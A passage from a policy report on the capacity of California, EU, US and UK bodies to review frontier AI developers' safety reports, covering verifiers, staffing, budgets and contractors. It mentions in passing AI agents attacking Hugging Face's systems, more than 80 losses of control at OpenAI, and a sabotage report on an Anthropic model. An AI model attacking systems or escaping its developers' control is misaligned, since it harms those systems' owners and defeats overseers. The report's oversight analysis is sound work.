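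Most of the evidence from the summer's incidents came from sources other than the confidential reports that SB 53 requires. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, outside investigators described what the agents did, and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed many of the other incidents. According to KPBS, the lawsuit draws partly on those disclosures. The confidential reports have played no visible part, so it is too early to credit them with producing evidence for stronger rules.

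### Independent verifiers and auditors

Newsom's executive order of September 18 moved California closer to routine checks. It gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until November 16 to recommend how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

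The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two laws Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

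Neither law requires a developer to use these organizations or auditors. A careful company might hire one to verify its claims, but a company with weak evidence can decline to do so. The laws could still make a later requirement easier to introduce, since the state would already know who was qualified.

#### The November recommendations

The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would make verification compulsory for major developers. The Government Operations Agency published it on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it two days later. Under its proposals, checking would work roughly like this:

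1. The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency.
2. Licensed verification organizations turn those standards into test procedures.
3. The verifiers get enough access to assess models throughout training, development and deployment.
4. They give state regulators their findings without redactions.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a verifier could have examined OpenAI's evidence on autonomy before the release, without waiting for a watchdog to complain. The state would have received the result even if it was embarrassing. Officials would still have to read the findings closely enough to notice if the verifier had been careless or lenient.

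Verifiers may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The panel therefore recommended that the state be able to revoke the license of a verifier that loses its independence or expertise, CalMatters reports. It also suggested that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, which would remove much of the pressure.

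The report's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They would also require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and officials could then compare a company's figure with a verifier's findings. The state could also limit this automation.

In an emergency, the state could order a developer to shut down a model. It would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and it would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Cal OES would have to investigate after every such order, which requires much more than reading a company's incident report.

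None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it, and lawmakers couldn't introduce new bills until they returned on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation on the company's behalf. He had helped lead the 2025 California report that recommended checking developers' claims.

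#### Illinois and New York

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, even of developers that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CalMatters describes both states' laws as similar to SB 53, but the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was stricter. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under a rule like that, a state could challenge a weak safety plan even if the company followed it exactly. An Illinois audit could show whether a company had followed its plan. Many of the same companies operate under California's law, so the results would be useful to Bonta's successors if Illinois published or shared them.

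## Who does the reviewing, and with what expertise?

The AI Office has more than 40 people in its AI safety unit. California's governor asked for two posts at Cal OES to handle everything developers send the agency under SB 53. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but it is unclear how many people work there. Technical review requires specialists, and frontier developers can pay them far more than any of these authorities can.

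### The AI Office's staff

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the clearest count of the European Commission's AI Office staff in 2026, before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

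Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity as a strength. That expertise helps an examiner judge a hacking test or a company's defenses against theft. But Model Reports also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and her count doesn't show how many people specialize in those.

Many of the other 100 or so staff do unrelated work. One of the office's six units promotes excellence in AI and robotics, and the European Commission lists economists and administrative assistants among the office's staff. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit are the most relevant to developers' reports. Together they had 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Subtracting the safety unit's staff leaves about 30 in regulation and compliance.

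*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on July 31 that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 posts for 2027, subject to the budget, and took applications until September 8. The two figures probably describe largely the same posts.

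The new staff may not spend all their time on models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the office also supervise many AI systems, such as chatbots whose developer built the underlying model. The Commission estimated that this work would require 38 new staff and 15 people from existing teams.

The job advertisement describes four kinds of work. Technology specialists would build and run tests of models and investigate possible violations alongside legal officers. Operations specialists would sort incoming messages, track each company's exchanges with the office, and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines. Paralegals would manage case files and do preliminary document reviews. Receiving a report and checking that it is complete would therefore fall mostly to operations specialists and paralegals. Technology specialists would probably examine the evidence. The Commission doesn't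 say how many of the 40 posts are for each group.

The advertisement also mentions "structured reviews" that operations specialists would help organize. The Commission doesn't explain the term, but the wording suggests that the office has, or plans to have, a regular procedure for some of its reviews.

### The scientific adviser and the panel

The office took more than a year and a half to fill its top scientific post, lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024. In May 2025, when the post was still vacant, Euronews reported that the European Commission wanted a European if possible. In the summer of 2026, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) identified the adviser as Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. His expertise fits the job,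 but he also advises on innovation and AI adoption, so he can't spend all his time on developers' evidence.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, more than Virkkunen counted in the safety unit. According to STM's *EU Commission seeks experts for scientific panel to advise on AI*, candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent and expertise in AI or a related field, and could not have financial ties to AI providers.

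The panel can alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold, which would be useful if a small company built a surprisingly capable one. But the panel could issue an alert without having read any developer's report. It is unclear whether panel members can read unredacted Model Reports.

### Budgets in Washington

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST (2026) put CAISI's existing funding at $11 million and requested $28 million for 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. It is unclear whether Congress has approved the increase.

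The extra $17 million wouldn't all pay for examining models. NIST's stated aims for it include faster AI innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and American dominance of the market.

CAISI's headcount is unclear, as is the number of people who left when Commerce reorganized its predecessor in 2025. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing power or contractors. BIS's 2024 spending on AI reporting and the number of people it assigned to the work are also unclear.

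### Two posts at Cal OES

For the 2026–27 fiscal year, Governor Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 a year to carry out SB 53 at Cal OES, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The money was to set up channels for receiving incident reports and confidential risk summaries. The agenda doesn't mention anyone to examine these submissions, even though SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports.

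Two posts is very few for an agency with about 1,900. In the same budget, Newsom proposed three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. SB 53 may have received so little attention partly because lawmakers amended the bill late and their estimate of its cost left out Cal OES.

Newsom proposed much more for the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. It would get eight posts, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. Under his proposal, four times as many people would enforce the law as would receive reports under it. On March 5, 2026, the committee's staff recommended postponing a decision on both requests. It is unclear how much lawmakers finally approved.

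Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject. Michael Chen worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide to SB 53, while at Oxford and has since joined the office, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. They don't describe his job there.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it tests advanced models for a government but doesn't enforce a law. It started with £100 million in funding and had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

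| Authority | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (2026, before August) | €46.5 million (reported in fall 2025) |
| CAISI | Unclear | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| BIS, AI reporting in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cal OES, SB 53 work | 2 posts proposed for 2026–27 | $618,000 a year proposed from 2026–27 |
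| California Department of Justice, SB 53 work | 8 posts proposed for 2026–27 | $2.2 million proposed for 2026–27, then $2.1 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, around 90 of them technical (August 2025) | £100 million at its start in 2023 |

The amounts in the last column aren't directly comparable. The British figure is the institute's initial funding, while the American figures are annual. California's figures cover only SB 53, whereas the AI Office's budget also covers work unrelated to frontier models.

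### How much work is one Model Report?

No authority has published an estimate of how long it takes to review a developer's report properly. The rough calculation below is for a full Model Report of the kind the EU's Code of Practice requires, and every number in it is an assumption.

| Task | Working days for one person |
|---|---|
| Check that the report is complete and compare it with the company's framework and earlier reports | 5 |
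| Examine the evidence on the four required risks, at 10 days each | 40 |
| Examine the safeguards and the protection of the model's weights | 10 |
| Write questions and assess two rounds of answers | 15 |
| Write up the judgement and have a colleague check it | 10 |
| Total | 80 |

A team of four could do this in 20 working days. METR took about that long to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, although its published dates don't show how many hours its staff worked. As another rough check, the UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender, lists an outside review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods for about £64,000, which would buy 64 days of work at £1,000 a day.

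The annual workload depends on how many reports arrive. About ten developers received the AI Office's safety questions in August 2026. Suppose each sends two full reports a year, which take 80 days each to review, and two updates, which take 20 days each. Reviewing the full reports would take 1,600 days a year, and the updates would take 400. If an examiner has 200 days a year for reviews after vacation, training and meetings, the office would need ten full-time examiners.

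This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If there were half as many reports and each took half as long, two or three people would be enough. If there were twice as many and each took twice as long, the office would need 40 people, roughly the whole safety unit.

If ten is about right, the AI Office in theory has enough people to review every report. But that would take about a quarter of the safety unit, which also has to handle incident reports, answers to formal questions and its own tests. A sensible compromise would be to review a company's first report thoroughly, because later reports can build on earlier ones that nobody challenged, and then concentrate on changes.

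Testing the models would take far more people. If three testers each spent 20 days on each of the four risks, one model would take 240 person-days. Testing twenty models a year would occupy 24 people full-time, in addition to the ten who read the reports.

Cal OES would have a harder time. Two people have about 400 working days a year between them. If OpenAI had been required to report each of its more than 80 losses of control, and each report had taken three days to examine, this would have taken more than 240 of those days. The same two people might also have to run the portal and read every large developer's risk summaries.

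### Pay and slow hiring

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. Eunews (2024) reported in May that 140 people would work there. By December it had about 85, and about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Euronews reported 100 staff in May 2025, with 140 planned by the end of that year. Virkkunen's 2026 reply put the staff at just over 140.

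Pay is one reason hiring is hard. Transformer found recent AI Office job postings with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries, but technical employees at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says hiring also takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait.

The pool shrinks further because applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. There is also political pressure to recruit from all 27 member countries, although András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubted that any rule requires it. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay them more than typical civil servants earn. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

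Low pay doesn't rule out good examiners. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Some reviewing doesn't require expensive engineering skills. For example, a careful social scientist could have found the problems METR identified in Anthropic's employee survey. But an examiner who had never worked on training that affects a model's written reasoning might not know which question to ask when judging its effects.

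The short contracts may be a bigger problem than the pay. The new posts start with a one-year contract and can last at most six years. Examiners become more useful with each report they review from the same company, because they remember what it promised last time and which of its answers turned out to be wrong. The AI Office would lose that knowledge when its most experienced contract staff reached the six-year limit, unless it gave them permanent jobs.

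Some outsiders want a much larger office. Voss argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people, according to Transformer. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. On the estimate above, reading Model Reports wouldn't take 160 people, but also testing the models and investigating several companies at once might.

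### Moving between regulators and developers

Since working on the Carnegie guide, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI. Chen went to Cal OES. These moves show how few people know this field well and that developers and regulators recruit from the same group, but they don't show that anyone behaved badly.

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. The six-year limit strengthens that reason in the EU, because every contract employee will eventually need another job and AI companies are obvious employers. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to the new posts. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving the office would weaken the incentive to go easy on developers, but it would put off applicants the office already struggles to attract.

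A reviewer who has just left a developer may also have a conflict of interest, because they may trust former colleagues too much or own shares in the company. But former employees know which results a company tends to leave out of a report. Barring them from their old employer's files for at least a few years would preserve most of that benefit, since they could still review its competitors.

### Can contractors fill the gap?

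The AI Office has hired outside specialists to make up for some of what it lacks. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million worth of technical help, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The call for bids, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks:

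- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- Cyberattacks
- Loss of control
- Harmful manipulation
- "Sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The sixth is for software and cloud computing to test AI agents. Contractors for the five risks hold workshops with the office to work out how harm could happen and where to set thresholds. They also build tests that only the Commission can see, so developers can't train their models to pass them. On request, they can attack a model's safeguards or run trials to measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

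*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), by FAR.AI's staff, reports that a group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, won the weapons contract. The group will work with the office for three years and includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modeling, with three more organizations as subcontractors. Few governments could quickly hire that range of specialists as permanent staff, and contracting lets the office pay for a difficult trial only when it needs one.

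Hiring contractors took time, though. FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026, nine months after the Commission opened the bidding. The €9 million is also not a large sum, since it covers three years, or €3 million a year. If one specialist costs €150,000 a year, that would pay for 20 people across all six contracts, before any spending on software or computing power.

Most of the contracted work concerns tests and knowledge of risks, and the call for bids doesn't list reading Model Reports among the tasks. A contractor's standard procedure for assessing risk could help an official see what a developer's assessment lacks. But someone still has to apply it to the developer's evidence, and strict confidentiality rules may limit how much of an unredacted report the office can share with outsiders.

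The pool of contractors is small as well. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological threat tests (SecureBio, 2026). It can apply what it learns from one contract to the other, which could help both governments, but a blind spot at one small organization could also affect tests on both sides of the Atlantic. A contractor that also worked for developers would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor the developers had hired.

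Officials also need enough expertise to manage contractors. If a contractor reports that a model gives novices little help with a weapon, someone at the office has to be able to tell whether the trial was too small or the volunteers had too little time. Otherwise the office would be trusting the contractor's report instead of the developer's.
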